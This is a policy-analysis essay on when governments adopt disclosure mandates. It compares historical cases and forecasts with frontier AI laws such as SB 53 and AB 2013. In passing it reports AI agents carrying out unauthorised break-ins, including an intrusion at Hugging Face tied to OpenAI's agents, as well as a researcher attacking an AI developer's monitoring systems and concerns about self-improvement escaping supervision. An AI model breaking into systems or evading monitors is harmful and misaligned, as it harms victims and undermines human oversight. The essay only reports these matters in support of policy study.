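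In every case, the harm was at least partly hidden, so this cannot explain why some mandates passed and others did not. It seems to be why people propose disclosure. Nearly every case also had a template, which saves lawmakers from inventing a rule and makes it harder for companies to call the rule unworkable. But Congress passed no general mandate for reporting medical errors or data breaches, even though it had state models for both, while California passed its 2002 breach law without a model.

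Clear triggers were no more typical of the successes than of the failures. They preceded four of the seven successes and three of the four failures. Triggers did matter in some cases, such as the toxic release amendment, which passed by one vote, a year after the Bhopal disaster.

Support from large companies also had mixed results. Food makers who wanted a uniform national label helped pass the 1990 act. Cigarette makers also wanted a national rule, and got one that protected them from stronger rules. Banks and software companies wanted a national breach law, but supporters of the state laws would not give those up to get it. Industry support seems to help when the people who want disclosure have little to lose from a uniform rule. Strong business opposition weakened the accounts and toxic release laws but did not stop them from passing.

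Only two conditions were noticeably more common among the seven successes than the four failures: a voluntary scheme had at least partly failed, and disclosure was a compromise in place of a stricter proposal. Each was present in four of the successes and one of the failures. Both are plausible causes, because a failed voluntary scheme undermines the argument that companies will disclose anyway, and a stricter proposal makes disclosure look moderate, as SB 1047 did for SB 53.

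### Disasters and alarm

Governments can adopt disclosure rules without a disaster to prompt them. The EU did so for general-purpose AI, and the American nutrition labelling act and the first state frontier AI laws also passed without one. So did the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which requires American banks to report where they lend. Fung and colleagues trace it to neighbourhood groups that had documented banks' retreat from inner cities, and to earlier reporting rules in states such as Illinois. Banks said the law would serve no useful purpose. It passed the Senate by 47 votes to 45 and the House by 177 to 147.

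The case of medical errors shows that public alarm is not enough to produce a disclosure requirement. Two weeks after the Institute of Medicine published its estimate of deaths from these errors, 51 percent of Americans polled knew of the report. Members of Congress from both parties introduced at least seven bills, and 15 state legislatures took up proposals. Congress provided $50 million for research and a patient safety office, but it never required hospitals to report errors publicly.

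Fung and colleagues suggest that the pressure faded because an error usually harms one patient at a time, most people seldom go to hospital, and patients often never learn that there was an error. By 2000, 80 companies and public bodies that bought health care for their employees had joined the Leapfrog Group to improve patient safety. They had the money and the motive to keep pushing, but they decided to use their buying power with hospitals instead of campaigning for a law.

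The search for a compromise also worked against disclosure in the hospital debate, because doctors could offer confidential reporting as a milder alternative, and Congress chose it. In California's AI debate, disclosure was itself the milder alternative to liability and mandatory shutdown.

### How little the cases can prove

Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and only eleven of these cases have an outcome. Even the two conditions that lean towards success could do so by luck. Suppose a failed voluntary scheme had nothing to do with passing a mandate, and the five cases that had one were scattered at random among the seven successes and four failures. The chance that at least four of the five would fall among the successes is

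(35 × 4 + 21) / 462 ≈ 0.35.

Of the 462 ways to pick five cases from the eleven, 140 include exactly four successes and 21 include five. Random selection would therefore produce at least four successes about one time in three, so this pattern is weak evidence.

The result also depends on judgement. If the ratings for the EU's trigger and for the failure of voluntary nutrition labels both changed from "partly" to "no", the failed cases would have a higher average than the successful ones.

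Well-known cases are also not typical. *An Unlikely Policy Innovation* counted 133 final federal rules between 1996 and 2005 that required companies or other organisations to disclose standardised information. Many covered details such as serving sizes on food labels or the sodium content of over-the-counter medicines. Regulators can adopt such rules under existing laws with little public attention, so a list of famous statutes exaggerates the role of scandal. Cases that produced no mandate are even harder to sample, because nobody lists the mandates that lawmakers never seriously considered.

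The same chapter observes that lawmakers adopted many disclosure policies as last-minute additions to larger bills. The toxic release inventory and Europe's rules for general-purpose models were both added this way, and none of the four failures was. Being attached to a bill that must pass may matter more than any of the six conditions. But this pattern came from looking at the outcomes first, and any search through eleven cases will find some pattern, so testing it would require new cases.

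### Theories of when mandates pass

The political scientist James Q. Wilson proposed a more general explanation in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He considered rules whose costs fall on a few companies while the benefits are spread thinly over the public. Fung and colleagues quote his remark that "it may seem astonishing that regulation of this sort is ever passed". Wilson argued that such rules need a political entrepreneur who takes up the cause of people who have not organised themselves.

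Wilson's theory describes the opposition well. Manufacturers narrowed the toxic release law, and hospitals blocked public reporting of errors. But nearly every case in the table has the same distribution of costs and benefits, so that distribution cannot explain the different outcomes. The presence of an entrepreneur does not explain them either. Waxman, Simitian and Wiener succeeded, but the failed breach and medical error bills also had energetic sponsors. The theory also leaves out companies that expect to gain from a mandate, such as makers of healthier foods. In *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book, DeLong notes that Wilson admitted he had not systematically selected the agencies it covers.

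John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) puts more weight on timing. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises Kingdon's three "streams", which usually run separately: problems that officials recognise, proposals that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. When they meet, a short-lived "policy window" opens for people who already have a proposal. In 1933 the hearings drew attention to the problem, English company law and the state laws supplied proposals, and Roosevelt's election changed the politics.

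Kingdon also recognised that a policymaker's personal experience can help put a problem on the agenda. This fits California's breach law better than any of the six conditions does, because the payroll breach had exposed legislators' own records.

Later scholars separated the window in which a subject reaches the agenda from the window in which lawmakers adopt a policy. Signé explains that veto powers and party numbers matter more in the later stage. The federal breach bills, for example, easily reached the agenda and then stalled between committees. The distinction also helps explain why public attention does not guarantee a law. Signé cites Schiff (2024), who found that social media attention to AI influenced the congressional agenda when people discussed its economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethics.

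The weakness of Kingdon's framework is its flexibility, because it is easy to say after the fact that the three streams met if a law passed and did not meet if a bill failed. Signé reports that scholars have long disputed whether the framework yields testable hypotheses or only describes what happened. Some have proposed measurable indicators for each stream, such as the cost of a proposal and the strength of organised opposition.

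Thomas Birkland made one part of the theory more precise by defining a "potential focusing event". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, describes this as an event that is sudden and relatively rare, causes or reveals harm to a definable place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He added "potential" because many disasters lead to no change, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings capture attention but seldom change policy.

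Birkland's definition of a focusing event helps explain the medical errors case. Bhopal was a focusing event, while the Institute of Medicine's figure was a statistic about scattered deaths, which political scientists call an indicator. The Surgeon General's report on smoking was also closer to an indicator. But ChoicePoint's sale of records to criminals fits the definition fairly well, and Congress still did not pass a general breach law. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that single events rarely create an opportunity for policy change, and that experience builds up over several events, including those in neighbouring jurisdictions. The leak in West Virginia eight months after Bhopal may therefore have mattered more than its size suggests.

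Fung and colleagues give crises a more specific role. A crisis temporarily weakens the companies that would normally block a mandate, and it gets scattered beneficiaries to pay attention at the same time. The companies keep enough power to shape the details, so the law starts as a compromise. This account closely fits the securities and toxic release laws, but it fits nutrition labels and the state AI laws only if "crisis" includes any problem that worries lawmakers. It is better at explaining why some mandates, such as the securities laws, grow stronger after they pass.

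Companies can also try to prevent demand for a law by making voluntary improvements first. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as deterrence. Suppose a law would be worth 25 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 10, so they would gain 15 by campaigning. If companies first make improvements worth 16 to consumers, the law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost. The companies then avoid a rule that might have cost them more than the improvements did.

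Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their toxic releases where growing membership of conservation groups made regulation more likely. This is evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation, but it doesn't show how many laws they avoided. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, used experiments on voters, activists and government officials to test whether voluntary action reduces demand for regulation. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

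If this theory is right, the table omits the cases where voluntary disclosure satisfied people, because no one demanded a mandate and the cases never became famous. The voluntary schemes that preceded mandates were the ones that fell short. Frontier developers' promises to the White House and at Seoul had obvious gaps, and some companies ignored or reinterpreted them, so they were poorly suited to deterring a law. The promises also gave California's legislators a model for their law.

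### Passing a law and achieving its aim

The conditions that help a mandate to pass can also weaken it. Compromise and industry support made the 1965 cigarette label possible, and are also why it required so little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in AB 2013, a 2024 California law on the data used to train generative AI.

Supporters hoped AB 2013 would help people protect their privacy, detect bias and defend their copyright. Industry groups objected that its terms were vague and that it would expose trade secrets. Amendments then replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and let developers give a general range for the amount of data. The law took effect in January 2026. Google posted one brief statement for services from Search to YouTube, saying its datasets "may include" copyrighted material.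 OpenAI's statement was also short and general. Anthropic gave more detail. xAI sued to block the law.

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between a mandate like this and its purpose. The "specification gap" is the difference between what the law requires developers to disclose and what people using the information need. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book needs a way to search the training data, and no current law requires developers to provide one. The toxic release inventory had a similar gap because it reported how many pounds of chemicals were released, while its users wanted to know how dangerous the releases were.

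The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what the law requires and what anyone checks. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, so the state would probably have to use its general unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Full disclosure could help copyright owners sue, so a developer may reasonably decide that breaking the law is safer. Outsiders cannot easily catch a false summary, because they cannot reliably tell from a model's answers what data it was trained on.

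AI policy documents often cite nutrition labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues point out that the government checks few of those either. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

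The "impact gap" remains even when disclosures are useful and accurate. Readers may not understand them or may have no alternative. If every leading developer trains on as much of the internet as it can, a customer who objects cannot switch to one that does not. Companies can also respond in unhelpful ways. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, manufacturers listed it as an ingredient more often because they were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little.

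Two older American laws show how differences in impact depend on what readers can do with the information. A 1959 law made labour unions publish their finances, after Senate hearings had exposed racketeering. Members had to visit a government reading room or pay by the page for copies. In 1997 the Labor Department answered about 8,000 requests, although the law covered 13 million members, and most users over the years were academics or business groups. Records under the mortgage disclosure law were at first just as inconvenient to get, because people had to ask for them at the bank. But in 1977 Congress told regulators to consider how well a bank served its local area before approving a merger. Neighbourhood groups could now use the figures to oppose mergers, and banks negotiated with them. Unions' published accounts gave their members no comparable bargaining power. Fung and colleagues report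 that banks pledged $8.8 billion in lending and other services under such agreements from 1977 to 1991, and more than $1 trillion from 1992 to 2000, though the later figure also reflects a wave of mergers.

The evidence on AB 2013 comes from its first weeks, and a court or the attorney general may still make developers disclose more. SB 53 has stronger enforcement because it names the attorney general as enforcer and allows penalties 400 times as large as those under AB 2013. Its vagueness about what developers must disclose may be harder to fix, because developers write their own safety frameworks.

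## Whether disclosure mandates for frontier AI can be anticipated

Whether a disclosure mandate will come, when, and what it will cover are separate predictions, and a forecaster can get one right and the others wrong. In September 2024, with SB 1047 on Governor Newsom's desk, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that California would soon regulate frontier developers. But the law took another year, and it required disclosure instead of imposing liability for disasters. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that its definition of a reportable incident would not cover the first serious break-in by AI agents.

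### The six conditions at four dates

The table shows how frontier AI rates on the six conditions from the historical cases, based only on what people knew at each date. Each "yes" again counts as one and "partly" as a half.

| Condition | Mid-2023 | September 2024 | September 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden harm | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Failed voluntary scheme | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
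| Trigger | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Template | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Split industry | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Compromise | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Total | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| What followed | Biden's order and the EU deal | Veto of SB 1047 | Signature of SB 53 | No federal law so far |

The mid-2023 total is well below the averages for the historical cases, which were 3.6 for the mandates that passed and 3.5 for those that came out weak or failed. A forecaster relying on the conditions would have expected little progress toward a mandate. But within six months, President Biden had ordered developers to report to the government and EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. Both measures had advantages that the six conditions leave out. Biden did not need Congress, and the EU's rules were part of a large bill that most governments wanted.

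In September 2024, a federal mandate looked closer than a Californian one. The Commerce Department had just proposed a rule requiring developers to report on their development work, cybersecurity and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Donald Trump won the election in November and revoked the order behind the rule in January 2025. The conditions also leave out elections. The conditions were more useful for suggesting what might follow if SB 1047 failed, because disclosure looks moderate next to a defeated liability bill.

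By September 2025 the total had reached 4.5, and a forecaster would rightly have expected Newsom to sign SB 53. But the forecaster could not have predicted from the conditions that legislators would delete the audit requirement.

The total for December 2026 is higher than for any of the eleven settled cases, but this is only weak evidence that a federal law will pass. The successes and failures had nearly the same average, and the federal breach bills failed over a preemption dispute despite a total of four. Congress has also been slow to pass disclosure bills for AI. Nextgov's *Bill sets transparency standards for AI models, including use of copyrighted material* (2024) reported that in December 2023 two House Democrats introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what developers disclose. In March 2026, Rep. Sara Jacobs's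 office (2026) announced a new version with sponsors from both parties. At the start of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, a 2025 act against publishing intimate images without consent.

This exercise makes the conditions look better at predicting mandates than they are, because two of the AI laws were among the cases used to derive them. Anyone who fills in the earlier columns now also knows what happened next, so only the last column is a real test.

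### From trigger to law

The time between past triggers and the laws that followed gives a rough idea of how long a law might take. The table lists the number of calendar months from each trigger to the law or order that followed.

| Trigger | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast on restaurant kitchens, November 1997 | Los Angeles County hygiene grades, December 1997 | 1 |
| California payroll breach, April 2002 | SB 1386, September 2002 | 5 |
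| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | 7 |
| SolarWinds hack, December 2020 | Cyber incident reporting act, March 2022 | 15 |
| SEC market study, April 1963 | Securities amendments, August 1964 | 16 |
| Surgeon General's report, January 1964 | Cigarette labelling act, July 1965 | 18 |
| Bhopal, December 1984 | Toxic release reporting, October 1986 | 22 |
| Vioxx withdrawal, September 2004 | Trial results law, September 2007 | 36 |
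| Stock market crash, October 1929 | Securities Act, May 1933 | 43 |
| ChoicePoint, February 2005 | No general federal law | 262 so far |
| Medical errors report, November 1999 | No national mandate | 325 so far |

Nine of these triggers required action by Congress, and seven led to a law, after 7 to 43 months. If Congress took as long after OpenAI's admission in July 2026, a federal AI law would come between February 2027 and February 2030. Five of the nine had led to a law within 22 months, which for AI would mean by May 2028. That count includes the two that never led to a law, because leaving them out would make Congress look faster than it is. Because these are well-known cases, seven in nine is not a reliable estimate of how often such triggers lead to a law.

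The time it appears to take to pass a disclosure law can depend heavily on which event starts the count. The Securities Act of 1933 came 43 months after the 1929 crash but only four months after Ferdinand Pecora took over the Senate hearings. Historians can choose the event that turned out to matter, but a forecaster in 1930 would not have known that the important hearings were three years away.

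A duty to disclose may not begin when the law passes. Companies covered by the cyber incident reporting act were still waiting for its final rule in November 2026.

### How forecasters did

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out only if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 30 cents, traders think the event has about a 30 percent chance. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

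Five of the forecasts below come from Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. They include *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* and *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who had recently left the White House, gave the 75 percent forecast in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The last forecast is the price in Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*.

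| Prediction | Date of forecast | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 20 September 2024 | 77% | Yes | 0.05 |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 51% | Yes | 0.24 |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 8 June 2025 | 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
| New York passes one in 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| New York passes one in 2025 | 8 June 2025 | 24% | Yes | 0.58 |
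| Newsom signs SB 53 by the end of September | Early September 2025 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| Congress regulates AI in 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | 1% | No | 0.00 |

Forecasts made in the last few weeks before a decision or deadline did well. Forecasts made several months earlier did no better than a coin toss on California and much worse on New York, whose legislature passed its bill in the same month that traders gave it a 24 percent chance. That score assumes that Governor Hochul's signature in December resolves the question. Seven forecasts, several of them on related questions, are too few to judge forecasters in general, but they fit the historical record, in which a bill's last steps are easier to predict than its first.

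Forecasting a veto at the governor's usual rate of about 15 percent would have done worse still on SB 1047, scoring 0.72. In an online discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, participants asked why forecasters put the chance so far above that rate. One answer was that Newsom wanted to be president and would personally take the blame for a bad law. Metaculus' question *Will California Senate Bill 1047 be enacted before October 1, 2024?* (2024) closed the day after the veto, so its final 1 percent chance of enactment is not evidence of foresight.

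Prediction markets on federal AI legislation have not yet resolved. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38 percent in November 2025 and 24 percent the following March. That same March, traders on the exchange Kalshi put the chance of a federal law regulating AI in 2026 at 32 percent, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* The Kalshi contract covers only laws that restrict how companies build, use or sell AI products, so a law that only required disclosure would not qualify. A similar contract on the exchange Polymarket cost 30 cents in May, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, but it had only about $1,900 available for trading. All these prices predate the July break-ins.

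Even a correct forecast about AI governance may not show whether governments will mandate disclosure. The annual State of AI Report predicted in October 2023 that global AI governance would make limited progress over the following year, TIME reported. Learn Prompting's *Key Takeaways from State of AI Report 2024 and 2025 Predictions* counts this prediction as correct. Yet the EU's binding rules became law within that year. In 2025 the report predicted that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* counts this prediction as partly resolved, because Trump signed an order within two months, but it relied on lawsuits instead of a ban, and the Court has not ruled.

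### Why AI is harder to predict

Most historical triggers were terrible for the people involved but left lawmakers time to respond. The first clear harm from frontier AI may be far larger, and a mandate that arrives 22 months later would then help little. A large first harm could also change what lawmakers want. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that, after break-ins that injured nobody, senators were already negotiating a legal duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models. An incident with many deaths might lead straight to licensing or a ban, in which case a forecast of a disclosure mandate would be wrong.

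AI companies hold most of the evidence about AI, so the public may learn of an incident that could trigger a mandate only if someone discloses it. Everyone could see that gas had killed people in Bhopal, but the Hugging Face break-in became public because the victim noticed it. A forecaster who counts public incidents is therefore partly measuring how often developers choose to disclose them.

AI capabilities also change faster than legislatures act. SB 53 had been law for less than ten months when OpenAI's agents did something lawmakers had not provided for. Ziosi and colleagues note that in the year after the law passed, risks that had been hypothetical became documented concerns. A forecaster therefore has to guess what models will be able to do as well as what politicians will want.

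### Waiting for evidence or requiring it

Opponents of early mandates say lawmakers should first know what harm they are trying to prevent. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer argue that states already have consumer protection and civil rights laws, and that new AI rules would overwhelm small companies with paperwork. They say even a simple change to a start-up's privacy policy can cost $6,000 or more in legal fees. They want Congress to override state AI rules.

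The cost figures cited against the frontier laws are weak evidence because SB 53's heavier duties do not apply to small companies. The objection based on existing law is stronger, since California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission both investigated OpenAI in 2026 under powers they already had.

Supporters of early disclosure reply that waiting for evidence makes little sense if nobody has to produce it. The investigators knew where to look because Hugging Face had caught an intruder. Bommasani and colleagues recommend laws that generate evidence for later decisions. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, goes further and argues that if transformative AI may come soon, governments should do almost anything that would improve the outcome even slightly. That principle could justify nearly any rule, including a useless one, but the reporting duties and whistleblower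 protections the paper recommends are modest.

Much of the disagreement is about how large the harm could be, so people who agree on what a reporting law would cost can still disagree about whether it is worthwhile. If a law costs five developers $10 million a year each, and the worst disaster it could help prevent would cost $1 billion, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of that disaster by 5 percentage points to pay for itself. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points would be enough.

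The best argument for waiting is that early laws lock in early mistakes. California guessed which incidents would matter, and New York and Illinois copied its definitions almost word for word before anyone had tested them. Ziosi and colleagues accept that premature rules can entrench ineffective policies. Supporters of disclosure can answer that the gap in SB 53 was found quickly because the law had a definition to compare with the facts, and that OpenAI proposed an amendment within about a month of admitting its role. On balance, the events of 2026 support requiring incident reports early, with broad definitions, much more than they support writing detailed safety standards before anyone knows which ones work.

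### Rules that plan for the trigger

Lawmakers can reduce the need for prediction by deciding in advance what will happen if the facts change. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes this approach. It would cover companies that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training, but the regulator would have to review the computation threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. Each developer's safety framework would have to state which test results or behaviour require a response, and when the company must notify federal authorities.

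A capability threshold corresponds to the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but somebody has to measure the capability. If only the developer runs the tests, it can delay crossing the threshold by testing less. ARI proposes that government examiners test the models as well.

The regulator must also act when a company crosses the threshold. When voluntary labelling of raw meat fell short of its target, the Department of Agriculture took years to begin work on a rule, because it had promised only to consider one. A disclosure duty would be harder to postpone if it began automatically.

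Expiry dates can help or hurt disclosure, depending on what expires. ARI's whole plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This guarantees a review, but it also lets opponents end the law by blocking renewal, which is easier than repealing a permanent law once public interest has faded. The June House draft instead put a three-year limit on its ban on state laws. If Congress did nothing in that time, the states would regain their powers, so companies that wanted one national rule would have a reason to return to negotiations.

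### Internal use of AI for research

Developers increasingly use their own models, including unreleased ones, to write code, run experiments and help train the next generation of models. Some researchers fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI until people can no longer supervise the process, while others doubt that this will produce a sudden leap. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* reports "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. Customers cannot observe how developers use models internally, which makes this use a good test of whether anyone can predict the next disclosure mandate.

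There is already a small duty to build on. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and the EU's Code of Practice asks how a developer has used a model in building others. But neither specifies what information about internal use a company must give, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They propose questions in four categories:

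- capabilities, such as how internal models score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing they use;
- usage, such as how long models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process an expert reviews;
- safety measures, such as whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors;
- governance, such as who has access and which uses the company forbids.

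Publishing some of the answers could do harm. If a company revealed that it had sharply shifted computing power to internal research, its rivals might make the same shift. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only summaries and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They expect this to deal with most of the risks, though they accept that a regulator might dislike what it reads. Outside access can also help developers find weaknesses. A researcher from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new ones.

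The proposals from 2026 largely agree on the form of a mandate. ARI's would require confidential quarterly reports on the automation of AI research, with important changes reported within four business days, the SEC's deadline for cybersecurity incidents. The government would publish combined figures once a year. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that Congress require transparency about how developers manage the risks of automating AI research. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation measure recursive self-improvement, and would replace the state laws with a national rule based on them. DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reported in October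 that a task force under Jay Clayton was also shaping the government's dealings with developers.

A mandate scores 3 out of 6 on the six conditions, below the average for both the successes and the failures. A template exists. Hidden harm, a failed voluntary scheme, a trigger and a split industry are each partly present. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, is only a partial trigger because the main model involved was for internal use, but OpenAI was testing it, not using it for research. Disclosure would not be a compromise, because no legislature has a serious proposal to restrict automated research.

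The content of a new disclosure mandate is easier to predict than its date. It would probably require regular, confidential reports to a government office, because the existing rules and the main proposals all lean toward that approach and developers would oppose publication. A new statute may not be needed, since New York's office can write rules under the RAISE Act from 2027 and could specify what reports on internal risks must contain long before Congress passes a law. A mandate to publish is much less likely unless a leak or an accident shows that a company concealed something serious about its internal use of AI.

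### What to watch

Several developments in 2027 would be worth more than another general forecast:

- Frontier AI provisions in a budget, defence or other bill that Congress has to pass would make a federal mandate more likely and probably bring it sooner. The toxic release inventory and the EU's rules both passed as parts of larger bills.
- A change in the preemption clause would show whether a deal is close. In September ARI (2026) and allied groups asked senators to let states go beyond the federal rules. That would win over supporters of the state laws, but companies that want a single rule would have less reason to back the bill.
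- More state laws on frontier models would increase the industry's demand for a national one. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws of some kind in the first half of the year, and suggested that federal pressure may have kept that number down.
- California's first summary of incident reports can appear from 1 January 2027. If it contains very few incidents for a year with so many known break-ins, the likeliest explanation is that the definitions are too narrow, and legislators would have a specific clause to amend.
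- If a victim or journalist uncovers a serious incident that a developer knew about and kept quiet, lawmakers would probably tighten reporting duties first. Concealment did more than losses to bring about the Securities Act.
- Draft rules from New York on internal use would be the clearest sign that the next mandate will come from a regulator.

Opinion polls and the number of bills are weaker signs. The medical errors report drew wide attention and several bills, but no national mandate.
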